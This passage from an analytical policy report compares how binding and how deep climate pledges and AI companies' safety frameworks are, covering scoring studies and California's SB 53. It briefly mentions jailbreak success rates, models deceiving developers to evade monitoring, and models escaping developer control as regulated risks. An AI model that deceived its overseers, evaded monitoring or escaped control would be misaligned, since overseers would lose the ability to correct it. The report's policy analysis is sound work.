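| Unconditional pledges, lenient rules | 53 | 3 | 9 |
| Unconditional pledges, strict rules | 52 | 4 | 8 |
| Conditional pledges, lenient rules | 51 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional pledges, strict rules | 49 | 7 | 5 |

The third column shows depth, and the fourth shows adequacy. As a group, the pledges required a cut of 5 to 13 percent from the baseline, so they had some depth, but they were inadequate under every interpretation.

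The total combines pledges that differed greatly between countries. *How Ambitious Are China and India's Emissions Intensity Targets?* (Stern and Jotzo, 2010) concluded that China would need ambitious policies to reach its target of 40 to 45 percent, while India might reach its target of 20 to 25 percent with few or no new policies. Russia promised to keep its emissions 15 to 25 percent below their 1990 level when they were already lower than that. The European Union's unconditional pledge of 20 percent repeated a target it had put into law earlier in 2009, so the accord added little.

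Voluntary pledges were also easy to take back. Japan had promised to cut emissions by 25 percent from 1990 if other large emitters acted too. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it shut down its nuclear reactors, and in 2013 it replaced the pledge with one that allowed emissions slightly above their 1990 level.

### What Paris makes binding

The Paris Agreement is a treaty, and some of its duties are binding. Each party must prepare and communicate a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and submit a new one every five years. It must explain the pledge, account for it and report on progress. It must also pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" what it has pledged, but the treaty does not require it to succeed. The pledges are recorded in a public register outside the treaty.

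Negotiators of the Paris Agreement took great care over which provisions would be binding. The final draft said that developed countries "shall" take on economy-wide targets. The American delegation objected because a binding target might have needed the Senate's consent, and the secretariat changed "shall" to "should" as a technical correction.

The provisions on substance are vaguer. Each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". Experts review the reports, and a committee, which the treaty describes as non-punitive, helps parties that fall behind. In Raustiala's terms, the agreement has binding procedures, moderate structure and substance that each government largely decides for itself.

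Countries have a mixed record of following even the binding procedures. Governments were due to submit their pledges for 2035 by February 2025, but only about two thirds of countries had done so by October 2026, according to the UNEP executive summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

### What the 2026 ratings measure

UNEP and Climate Action Tracker, a project of two research institutes, publish yearly assessments that combine depth and adequacy. Readers can measure depth by comparing the warming expected if governments meet their pledges with the warming expected under current policies, and adequacy by comparing the pledges with a temperature goal.

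| Projected warming by 2100 | UNEP, October 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| 2030 and 2035 pledges | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Pledges and long-term targets | 2.1°C | 2.1°C |

The UNEP figures come from the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) and the others from Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). Meeting the near-term pledges would lower projected warming by only 0.1 or 0.2°C. The last Climate Action Tracker row leaves out some announced net-zero targets. Warming reaches 1.9°C in the tracker's most optimistic scenario, which includes them all.

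When a country's pledge allows more emissions than the country is projected to produce, Climate Action Tracker uses the projection instead. This treats the pledge as having zero depth and prevents one country's loose target from cancelling another's cut. Emissions trading under the Kyoto Protocol let loose targets cancel cuts in this way.

These figures show only the depth that remains after governments have begun to act on their pledges. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the policies then in place implied just under 4°C of warming and the first pledges 3 to 3.5°C, a reduction of between 0.5 and 1°C, according to UNEP's *排出ギャップ報告書2025* (2025), the Japanese translation of its previous report. Current policies alone now imply less warming than those first pledges did. Some of that improvement is probably due to Paris, but UNEP notes that solar and wind power have spread faster than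 even the most optimistic forecasts.

Withdrawals can also distort the figures. The gap between pledges and current policies appeared to narrow in 2026, but the Mail & Guardian reports that this was largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the United States left the Paris Agreement. Suppose a country has pledged to emit 40 but would emit 60 under current policies. If it leaves, analysts replace the 40 with 60, and the gap of 20 disappears without anyone cutting emissions. Projected warming under the pledges rose over the same year, from 2.3–2.5°C in UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) to 2.6°C. A co-author of the new report, quoted in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, attributed the worse outlook to the American withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions.

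UNEP's best-known figure, the emissions gap, measures whether pledges are adequate. Countries' new pledges would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035, while the most ambitious path that UNEP still considers possible requires a cut of 45 percent. On that path, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Even if countries met their conditional pledges, they would emit 16 billion tonnes too much in 2035, or 6 billion too much for a path that stays below 2°C.

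The benchmark for adequacy can change, just as a baseline can. The 2035 gap is 16 billion tonnes, but it would have been 25 billion when measured against UNEP's previous path to 1.5°C, which assumed that cuts had begun in 2020. Pledges now look closer to adequate because UNEP replaced that path, which the world had already missed, with a weaker standard.

According to The New Indian Express' *India's emissions remain low per capita despite economic growth, says UNEP*, the only G20 members likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets with current policies are China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. The assessment for the European Union was inconclusive. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) commented that countries on track have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce. Most countries on course to comply have therefore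 made shallow pledges.

Russia is the clearest example. In 2020 it promised to keep its 2030 emissions at least 30 percent below their 1990 level, counting the carbon its forests absorb. By that measure, its emissions had already fallen by about half. Its 2035 pledge raises the target only to 33 to 35 percent.

China's pledge is harder to judge because China has promised to bring its emissions 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035 but has not said how high the peak will be. A higher peak would allow higher emissions in 2035. India's 2035 target limits emissions relative to the size of its economy, which is growing, so the target does not imply lower emissions than the 2030 one.

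A shallow pledge can still be fair. India, for example, emits much less per person than most large emitters. Climate Action Tracker's country ratings therefore assess a target's adequacy by comparing it both with the country's fair share of the global effort, based on considerations such as wealth and past emissions, and with the cuts that would be cheapest to make there.

### The International Court of Justice on the content of pledges

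The Paris Agreement requires each government to submit a climate pledge. In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, an advisory opinion requested by the United Nations General Assembly and issued in July 2025, the International Court of Justice unanimously concluded that governments have only limited discretion over what their pledges contain. Whether a state has complied therefore depends partly on the content of its pledge, as well as on whether it submitted one.

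The court derived this from the phrases about progression and highest possible ambition. It held that a state must prepare its pledge with stringent due diligence, and that the pledge must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal, which the court identified as 1.5°C. Each state's obligations vary with its past emissions, level of development and circumstances. When a state carries out its pledge, it must make a proper effort by taking measures capable of meeting the target, so missing the target is not automatically a breach.

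"Highest possible ambition" is as vague as the promise to cut river pollution "substantially", and until 2025 each government interpreted it for itself. The court's opinion that year ruled out the least demanding readings, so the phrase probably requires more now than it did in 2015. Suppose a state expects to emit 100 units without any new effort and pledges to stay below 120. Before the opinion, it could have claimed to comply with the treaty. A court that followed the opinion could find that a pledge requiring no new effort isn't the highest possible ambition of a state able to do more.

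The court's main test is adequacy, which can't be applied to one country without a rule for dividing up the global effort. The court listed relevant factors but gave no formula. UNEP's finding that warming will pass 1.5°C, at least temporarily, also lets lawyers dispute which path back to 1.5°C is consistent with the goal. The test of progression is easier to apply but weaker. A government whose last pledge allowed far more emissions than it was likely to produce can lower that limit considerably without promising any further cuts.

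The opinion is not binding, and China, Russia and the United States do not accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction. Its influence will depend largely on other courts, including national ones, and on whether governments cite it against each other. The court also found that customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. This duty applies to states outside the Paris Agreement, so leaving the treaty does not release the United States from it.

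### Is there a trade-off between binding form and depth?

Raustiala's theory predicts that governments will promise less in a binding agreement. The targets of seven large emitters seem at first to fit this prediction, since the percentages grew after Kyoto.

| | Kyoto, 2008–2012 (binding) | Copenhagen, 2020 (voluntary) | Paris, 2030 (voluntary target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 8% below 1990 | 20% below 1990 | 55% below 1990 |
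| Russia | No higher than 1990 | 15–25% below 1990 | 30% below 1990 |
| United States | 7% below 1990 (never ratified) | 17% below 2005 | 50–52% below 2005 (has left) |
| Canada | 6% below 1990 (withdrew) | 17% below 2005 | 40–45% below 2005 |
| Japan | 6% below 1990 | 25% below 1990 (later replaced) | 46% below 2013 |
| China | None | 40–45% less per unit of output than 2005 | Over 65% less per unit of output than 2005 |
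| India | None | 20–25% less per unit of output than 2005 | 45% less per unit of output than 2005 |

The later targets also had later deadlines, and clean energy had become much cheaper, so the percentages would probably have been larger even if the legal form had stayed the same. Economic shocks also changed how much further countries had to cut to meet their pledges. By 2009 the recession had helped bring the European Union's emissions to about 17 percent below their 1990 level, so its 20 percent pledge for 2020 required only a few more percentage points.

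Individual countries don't fit the prediction well. Russia's targets required nothing of it under any of the three agreements. Canada and the United States, at least on paper, accepted deeper targets when they were binding, the opposite of what a trade-off would suggest. Canada's binding target was 6 percent below its 1990 emissions, while its voluntary pledge at Copenhagen allowed emissions slightly above the 1990 level. The American target at Kyoto also required lower emissions than the one at Copenhagen, although the government that signed the Kyoto Protocol could not get it through the Senate. Both countries accepted deep binding targets in negotiations and then refused to be held to them, rather than asking for weaker targets at the start.

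Participation is better evidence for the voluntary form. China and India refused binding limits, so they probably would have made no pledge at all if voluntary ones had not been an option. The Kyoto Protocol also shows how a binding treaty can become shallower as governments try to keep members in it. After the United States dropped out, the protocol could not take effect unless Russia ratified it. In 2001 the other governments nearly doubled the forest credits Russia could claim, though it already had far more allowances than it needed.

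Non-binding targets haven't kept every country in the Paris Agreement either. The United States has left it twice. A deep commitment can evidently lose a government enough support at home to make it leave, whether or not the commitment is legally binding.

The European Union is the hardest case to classify because its target of a 55 percent emissions cut is voluntary under the Paris Agreement but legally binding within the Union under the European Climate Law of 2021. A comparison that records only the international agreement would attribute the target to a voluntary agreement alone, even though the Union's members also accepted it as law.

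## What scores of AI safety frameworks measure

People who score AI safety frameworks work mainly from the text, because nobody publishes a projection of how a developer would test and protect its models without a framework. Analysts of climate pledges, by contrast, can compare a pledge with a projection of the country's emissions. The most detailed framework scores come from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk.

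### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve had published one by the time Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks. They based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a standard they describe as aspirational. A low score therefore means a company has written down much less than one would expect from a nuclear operator. It doesn't show how dangerous the company's models are.

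The criteria form four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for. Risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and which test results would make it act. Risk treatment covers its safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

The researchers give each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion and combine these marks in fixed proportions. For example, 60 percent of the usual mark for protecting model weights from theft depends on how precisely the company defines its security measures, and 40 percent on proof that they are sufficient. Anthropic received 50 percent for the first and 25 percent for the second, which gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40 percent.

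| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
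| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for its May 2025 policy. The company released a new version in February 2026, after the scoring ended, so the score does not cover its 2026 policies.

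The peer ceiling is the score a company would get by matching the best of the twelve on each criterion. It is 54 percent, three times the median score, and Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that companies could promise much more by copying one another.

A promise that is easy for one company may be hard for another. Amazon received the highest mark for defining its security measures, partly because it named its encryption standards and its own key management service. Amazon already sells that service to its cloud customers, so a promise to keep using it probably has little depth, though the same promise could be deep for a start-up with a small security team. The researchers acknowledge that practices that work for one company may not work for another.

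### How discretionary wording lowers a score

Stelling and colleagues give a lower mark to a company that writes "we may consider" a measure than to one that writes "we will" take it. They reason that frameworks are supposed to settle how a company will respond to a danger before it appears, so that outsiders can examine the plan in advance. For some criteria they also give credit for outside audits, because an auditor can check what a company does even if its public promises are loose.

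The researchers found discretionary wording in most of the frameworks, often in the promises that would be hardest to keep. Most companies hedged about pausing development, and executives usually had the final say. But the researchers didn't mark this wording down consistently. OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" at critical capability levels, while xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The researchers call xAI's promise heavily hedged, yet both companies received 50 percent for their policy on halting development. OpenAI may have lost marks for not mentioning the withdrawal of models already in use.

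Readers can learn something about depth from hedged wording. A company that says it "may" pause can keep its promise without pausing, so the promise guarantees no depth. If the company says it "will" pause, it has to pause to keep its promise, but this guarantees some depth only if it would not have paused anyway.

Some companies also make their promises depend on what their rivals do. Meta's threshold for stopping development applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a particular attack. Anthropic's policy said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. In the notation used earlier, *r*, the highest risk the promise permits, rises when competitors become less careful. If several companies have such clauses, each could relax its safeguards in response to the others.

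### A clear threshold can still be too high

Stelling and colleagues say that they assess the presence of commitments, "not quality". A company can score well for defining the capability level at which it will add safeguards, even if it sets that level too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It can also score well for promising an outside audit and then choose an auditor who lacks the expertise or independence to do it properly.

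One criterion is whether a company has set numerical targets for its safeguards, such as a limit on the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Suppose jailbreaks succeed against company A's model 20 percent of the time, and the company promises to cut the rate below 5 percent. Company B's rate is 0.5 percent, and it promises to stay below 1 percent. Both companies have set a clear number and could receive full marks.

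If neither company would otherwise have changed anything, A's promise has a depth of 15 percentage points and B's has none, although B's limit is stricter. If attackers try so often that anything above 0.1 percent is unsafe, neither promise is adequate. The criterion would not measure depth or adequacy. In practice, none of the twelve companies scored above 10 percent on it.

The table sorts nine of the 65 criteria by what they measure. The third column shows how many of the 100 points each is worth, calculated from the published weights.

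| What the researchers look for | What it measures | Points | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors check the company | Form | 2.5 | 90% (G42) |
| A board committee oversees decisions about risk | Form | 2.5 | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) |
| Staff can report problems safely | Form | 0.8 | 90% (Anthropic, G42) |
| The company defines its security measures precisely | Substance | 2.6 | 90% (Amazon) |
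| It says how often it will test its models | Substance | 1.3 | 100% (Anthropic) |
| It will halt development if safeguards fall short | Substance | 3.3 | 50% (four companies) |
| It says how much risk it will accept | Adequacy | 2.3 | 75% (Meta) |
| It shows that its thresholds keep risk below that level | Adequacy | 3.3 | 50% (Google DeepMind) |
| It proves that its safeguards against misuse are sufficient | Adequacy | 1.8 | 25% (six companies) |

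Sorting the criteria is partly a matter of choice. This report follows Raustiala in counting precise security measures as substance rather than as part of legalization. The criteria on form all concern structure, since none of the 65 criteria covers whether a commitment is legally binding. A company earns marks on the adequacy criteria by arguing that its safeguards are good enough, whether or not they are.

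Companies do best on governance, where the peer ceiling is 75 percent, and worst on risk analysis, where it is 39 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy audits and risk committees from banks and power stations, but that nobody may yet know how to set and justify a limit on an AI model's risk. If so, the frameworks are most detailed about who checks the company and least detailed about whether its safeguards are enough.

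None of the 65 criteria compares a commitment with what the developer was doing before. One does require companies to justify departures from the risk limits used in other industries, and the peer ceiling compares companies with one another.

In at least one case, the researchers deliberately left out relevant evidence. In 2022 Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to look for dangers nobody has listed in advance. Its policy didn't mention this, so Anthropic received none of the 3.5 points available for internal efforts to find unknown risks. The researchers worried about giving credit for an experiment that Anthropic might since have dropped. That rule is sensible for scoring promises, but if Anthropic was still doing this work, it could have gained up to 3.5 points by writing it into the policy, without changing its practices.

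Smaller developers may find it easier to score well. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading in model capabilities. One explanation they offer is that such companies face less pressure to carry out what they write. A company that promises to lock down any model that can design a pathogen won't have to act on that promise if it never builds such a model. G42, an Emirati company, came third overall, though the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write its framework.

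### An early rubric and an index of companies

Two years earlier, when only four companies had published frameworks, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a way to grade them but didn't grade any. The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and a total of 21 more specific indicators to help with the grading.

The first criterion, credibility, is how likely a framework would be to keep risks to an acceptable level if the company followed it. Graders judge adequacy directly and don't have to use the industry's best practice as their standard. Alaga and colleagues say that the ideal framework might even forbid training any frontier model until someone could formally verify that it was safe. The second criterion, robustness, is whether the company has left a margin for error.

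The scores for compliance, empowerment and external scrutiny mostly measure structure, such as who monitors the staff and whether outsiders audit them. The transparency score measures whether outsiders can understand the promises and the reasons for them.

The remaining criterion, feasibility, comes closest to measuring depth, but it rewards commitments that are easy to meet. Graders consider how difficult the commitments are, whether anyone has done similar things before, and whether the company has the skills, money and track record to meet them. Alaga and colleagues reasonably want to avoid relying on safeguards that turn out to be impossible. But a company would score much higher for promising to continue its existing practice than for promising to build security it had never attempted.

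A low feasibility grade could therefore be a rough sign of depth, but it could also mean that the company had too few staff. Auditors would be best placed to tell the difference. Alaga and colleagues suggest giving them confidential information and letting them interview staff. Auditors could also use this access to learn what the company did before it made the promise.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

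Only four of the 37 indicators concern frameworks. The institute took them from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, but the panel gave its own grades. Other indicators cover what companies have done, such as running experiments to measure how much a model helps people cause harm, or protecting safeguards from customers who retrain the model. The institute also records whether companies have signed voluntary codes, but this is weak evidence of whether signing changed their conduct.

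The panel graded conduct against fixed standards, so a good grade doesn't show that a commitment caused the conduct. However, the Future of Life Institute has published four editions, and the latest carried over 35 of the 37 indicators from the previous one, so an earlier edition could serve as a record of what a company was doing before it made a new promise. That record would be incomplete because companies control what they disclose and the institute can't verify it. Spending on the security of model weights, for example, is rarely public.

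### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on the text of its framework, but lower in broader assessments. Stelling and colleagues also cite AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that includes companies' other safety work.

| Assessment | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues (framework text) | 20% | 21% |
| Future of Life Institute (frameworks only) | C | C- |
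| Future of Life Institute (overall) | C | D+ |
| AI Lab Watch (overall) | 20% | 5% |

Meta scored better in Stelling and colleagues' assessment because its commitments were more explicit. It received 41 percent for setting out how its models could lead to disasters, compared with 13 percent for Google DeepMind, which relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta also said more about looking for new risks after a model's release. The broader assessments also cover safety research and published test results, where Google DeepMind is stronger.

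Meta's lead is only about three quarters of a point before rounding. On the criterion about halting development, worth 3.25 points, Meta received 50 percent and Google DeepMind 10 percent, a difference of 1.3 points. If Google DeepMind had matched Meta on that criterion alone, it would have finished ahead. Meta promises to stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so the promise might seldom apply.

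The difference in coverage doesn't explain everything, because the Future of Life Institute's panel also put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta on frameworks. The panel may have seen newer texts, since both companies had updated their frameworks, and its members could weigh the four indicators however they liked. Still, the gap on frameworks is only one grade step, whereas on publicly sharing information Google DeepMind received a B- and Meta a D+.

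None of these rankings shows which company's framework requires the bigger change from that company. Meta's may well require more, because the same promise is deeper for a company whose existing practice is weaker. But strong promises alongside weak conduct could also mean that a company isn't keeping its promises.

### The case for scoring the text

Other people can check a score based on text. Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of their marks, one for each company on each criterion. Anyone who thinks xAI received too much credit for a passage that says "may" can look it up and give it a different mark. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't trace an average back to the judgements behind it.

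Scoring also makes changes in wording easier to notice. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during SaferAI's study and lost marks. In February 2025, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use, through further testing. In the next version, the company said only that it "may" do so. It also removed a numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate, from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

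Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, but note that Anthropic explained at length why in 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned such promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

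Outsiders often have only a company's published text to judge. Without an independent audit, they can't tell whether the company does more or less than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate companies that do more and overrate those that do less, and cite xAI's release of a model without the test results it had promised to share. But they argue that companies should put their main safety practices in writing, even though detailed promises may expose them to lawsuits. Regulators and courts also need a text to enforce, for example under California's law on frameworks.

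A weakened text can be indirect evidence that the original commitment was deep. Apart from lowering its legal risk, a company gains little by deleting a promise to do what it would do anyway, so one that changes "will" to "may" might expect the original promise to restrict what it does. The change doesn't prove that the company has weakened its safeguards, since it may have simplified the document and kept the practice.

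## Whether AI laws and frameworks ask for more than existing practice

The measured depth of an AI safety commitment can vary greatly with the baseline used. The baseline could be the developer's own practice before it made the commitment, its peers' practice, the practice of developers with no safety framework, what commercial interest alone would produce, or what the law already requires.

### Five baselines for one safeguard

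Suppose a developer promises that outside biologists will spend at least 200 hours trying to get dangerous help from each major model before its release. More testing is better, so depth here is the promised hours minus the baseline hours, or zero if the baseline is higher. The figures in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Hours of testing per model | Depth of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own practice in the previous year | 150 | 50 |
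| Typical practice of other developers with frameworks | 220 | 0 |
| Typical practice of developers without a framework | 20 | 180 |
| What commercial interest alone would produce | 80 | 120 |
| What the law already requires | 0 | 200 |

The developer's own practice is usually the best starting point, because it reflects the company's models, budget and staff. But the timing of the measurement matters. If the company raised its testing from 50 hours to 150 while drafting the promise, the promise may have caused that increase too, just as governments may have cut sulphur early because they expected the Helsinki Protocol.

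Peers' practice shows whether a promise is ahead of the industry, but not whether it changes what the company making it does. In the example, the company has to add 50 hours per model to keep a promise that its peers already exceed. Developers without a framework are an even worse guide, since their models may be too weak to help anyone build a weapon, and they may test very little for that reason.

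A company that cared only about profit would still run some tests, because a model that helped a terrorist would bring lawsuits and frighten away business customers. Nobody can observe how many tests such a company would run, and the number is probably lower than at a company whose staff worry about the danger. It is more useful as a guess at how much companies might test if competition became fiercer.

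The legal minimum makes the promise look deepest, but only by crediting it with the 150 hours the company was already doing. The law still matters, because a developer will generally do whichever is greater, what the law makes it do (*l*) or what it would do of its own accord (*v*). The baseline is therefore

*b* = max(*l*, *v*).

If *v* is between 80 and 150 hours, the promise has a depth of 50 to 120 hours. If a new law required 180 hours, the promise would add at most 20 hours.

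A promise to test for biological misuse was ordinary compared with what AI companies had written, but more unusual compared with what they reported doing. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 comparison cover biological weapons in some form, with Cohere's the exception. But CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

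### What SB 53 requires

California's Senate Bill 53 applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased model weights and managing risks from models it uses only internally.

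The law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of these subjects. A developer could plan 10 hours of biological testing or 200, and either plan would address the subject as the statute is worded. The developer must then follow its own framework, but it can change the framework, even to weaken it, if it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

The disclosure duties are more specific. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent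 danger of death or serious injury.

The definition of a critical incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore have a serious security failure without having to file an incident report with the state.

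Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties. Each penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause. The law also protects employees who report dangers or violations, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so.

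A committee analysis from the California Assembly called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. In the terms used here, the bill has high legality and moderate structure, and lets the developer decide most of the substance.

### Which developers have to change

Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill in September 2025, three weeks before the governor signed it, and wrote that its requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. Anthropic was describing its own good conduct, but outsiders can check part of the account because it had been publishing its policy since 2023 and had released reports on its models.

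The legislature partly agreed, finding in the statute that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is slightly more guarded than Anthropic, describing much of the law as codifying practices that major companies "already claim to follow".

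Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies as large developers, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All five appear on METR's list of companies with published frameworks. The law's central duty, to write and publish a framework, therefore required nothing new of most of the companies it covers.

Some of these companies may still have had to widen their frameworks. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control. Just before the law took effect, METR listed only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks for Meta, and the same risks plus AI self-improvement for OpenAI. Both companies may have been studying other risks without putting them in their frameworks, so the lists are better evidence that the frameworks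 had to change than that the testing did.

The table compares Anthropic with two invented developers.

| Duty under SB 53 | Anthropic | Large developer with no framework | Frontier developer with revenue of $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Already published one | New | Not required |
| Publish a report with each new model | Already published one | New | Shorter report |
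| Send summaries of internal-use risk to the state | New | New | Not required |
| Report critical incidents to the state | New | New | New |
| Pay up to $1 million per violation | New | New | Outside the penalty clause |

The law went beyond existing practice even for Anthropic. It required the Office of Emergency Services to create the channel for reporting incidents, so no developer could have been using it already. But sending a summary to a state office is much less work than building better security, and developers may have little to report because the law defines incidents narrowly.

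The law is deepest for a large developer that has no framework, or that publishes one but doesn't follow it. If xAI again released a model without test results it had promised, it could now face a fine. The law has no depth for developers below the computing threshold, however poor their practices are. Brookings reports a worry that some companies might deliberately stay just under one of the thresholds.

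This assessment uses existing practice as the baseline. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition could give developers growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. If that's right, existing practice is too high a baseline for later years, and the law will become deeper as competition increases.

### Anthropic's binding framework and its voluntary policy

In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, although it could have used its existing Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with SB 53. Anthropic said the new framework would cover SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the older policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law.

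Anthropic wrote both texts and kept both in use, so comparing them comes close to testing Raustiala's prediction that a party will promise less when its promise is binding. The binding text, the compliance framework, covers more kinds of risk. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, it deals with cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The thresholds in the voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

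The two documents also define a catastrophe differently. California's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the word for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The binding framework must therefore cover smaller disasters that the voluntary policy can leave out.

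The voluntary policy goes further in how Anthropic examines and explains its risks. It promises several things that SB 53 doesn't require:

- a Risk Report every three to six months, which has to explain whether and why the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks
- an account in each report of important changes in safeguards since the last one
- unredacted copies of the final reports for at least 200 employees
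- a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures
- a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals for security, alignment and safeguards.

Anthropic's summary of the compliance framework mentions none of these, so Anthropic appears to have kept them out of the text that California can enforce. Their depth varies. The Risk Reports resemble the system cards Anthropic already published, though the duty to weigh risks against benefits goes further. The annual review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a report on time without judging whether its safeguards were good enough.

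Anthropic says it will work towards regular, public external review of its Risk Reports, but it has to complete a review in only two situations. The first is when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with power over board appointments, requests one. The second is when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

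The voluntary policy is also least firm about its most demanding measures. Anthropic recommends that developers whose models can automate top-tier research should be able to stop even state-backed teams from stealing those models, but it describes this as an industry-wide recommendation that it can't commit to following alone. The Roadmap's goals are deliberately more ambitious than existing practice, but Anthropic says they are "not hard commitments". By contrast, it says without qualification that it will maintain or improve its existing protections against ordinary chemical and biological misuse.

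This fits Raustiala's prediction fairly well, but it has other possible explanations. SB 53 prescribes the subjects of the binding framework, so Anthropic had little choice about including cyberattacks. A company might also want a separate compliance document because regulators and its researchers define terms differently. And the voluntary policy contains promises that the law didn't require, so the law evidently hasn't stopped Anthropic from writing such promises down outside the binding framework.

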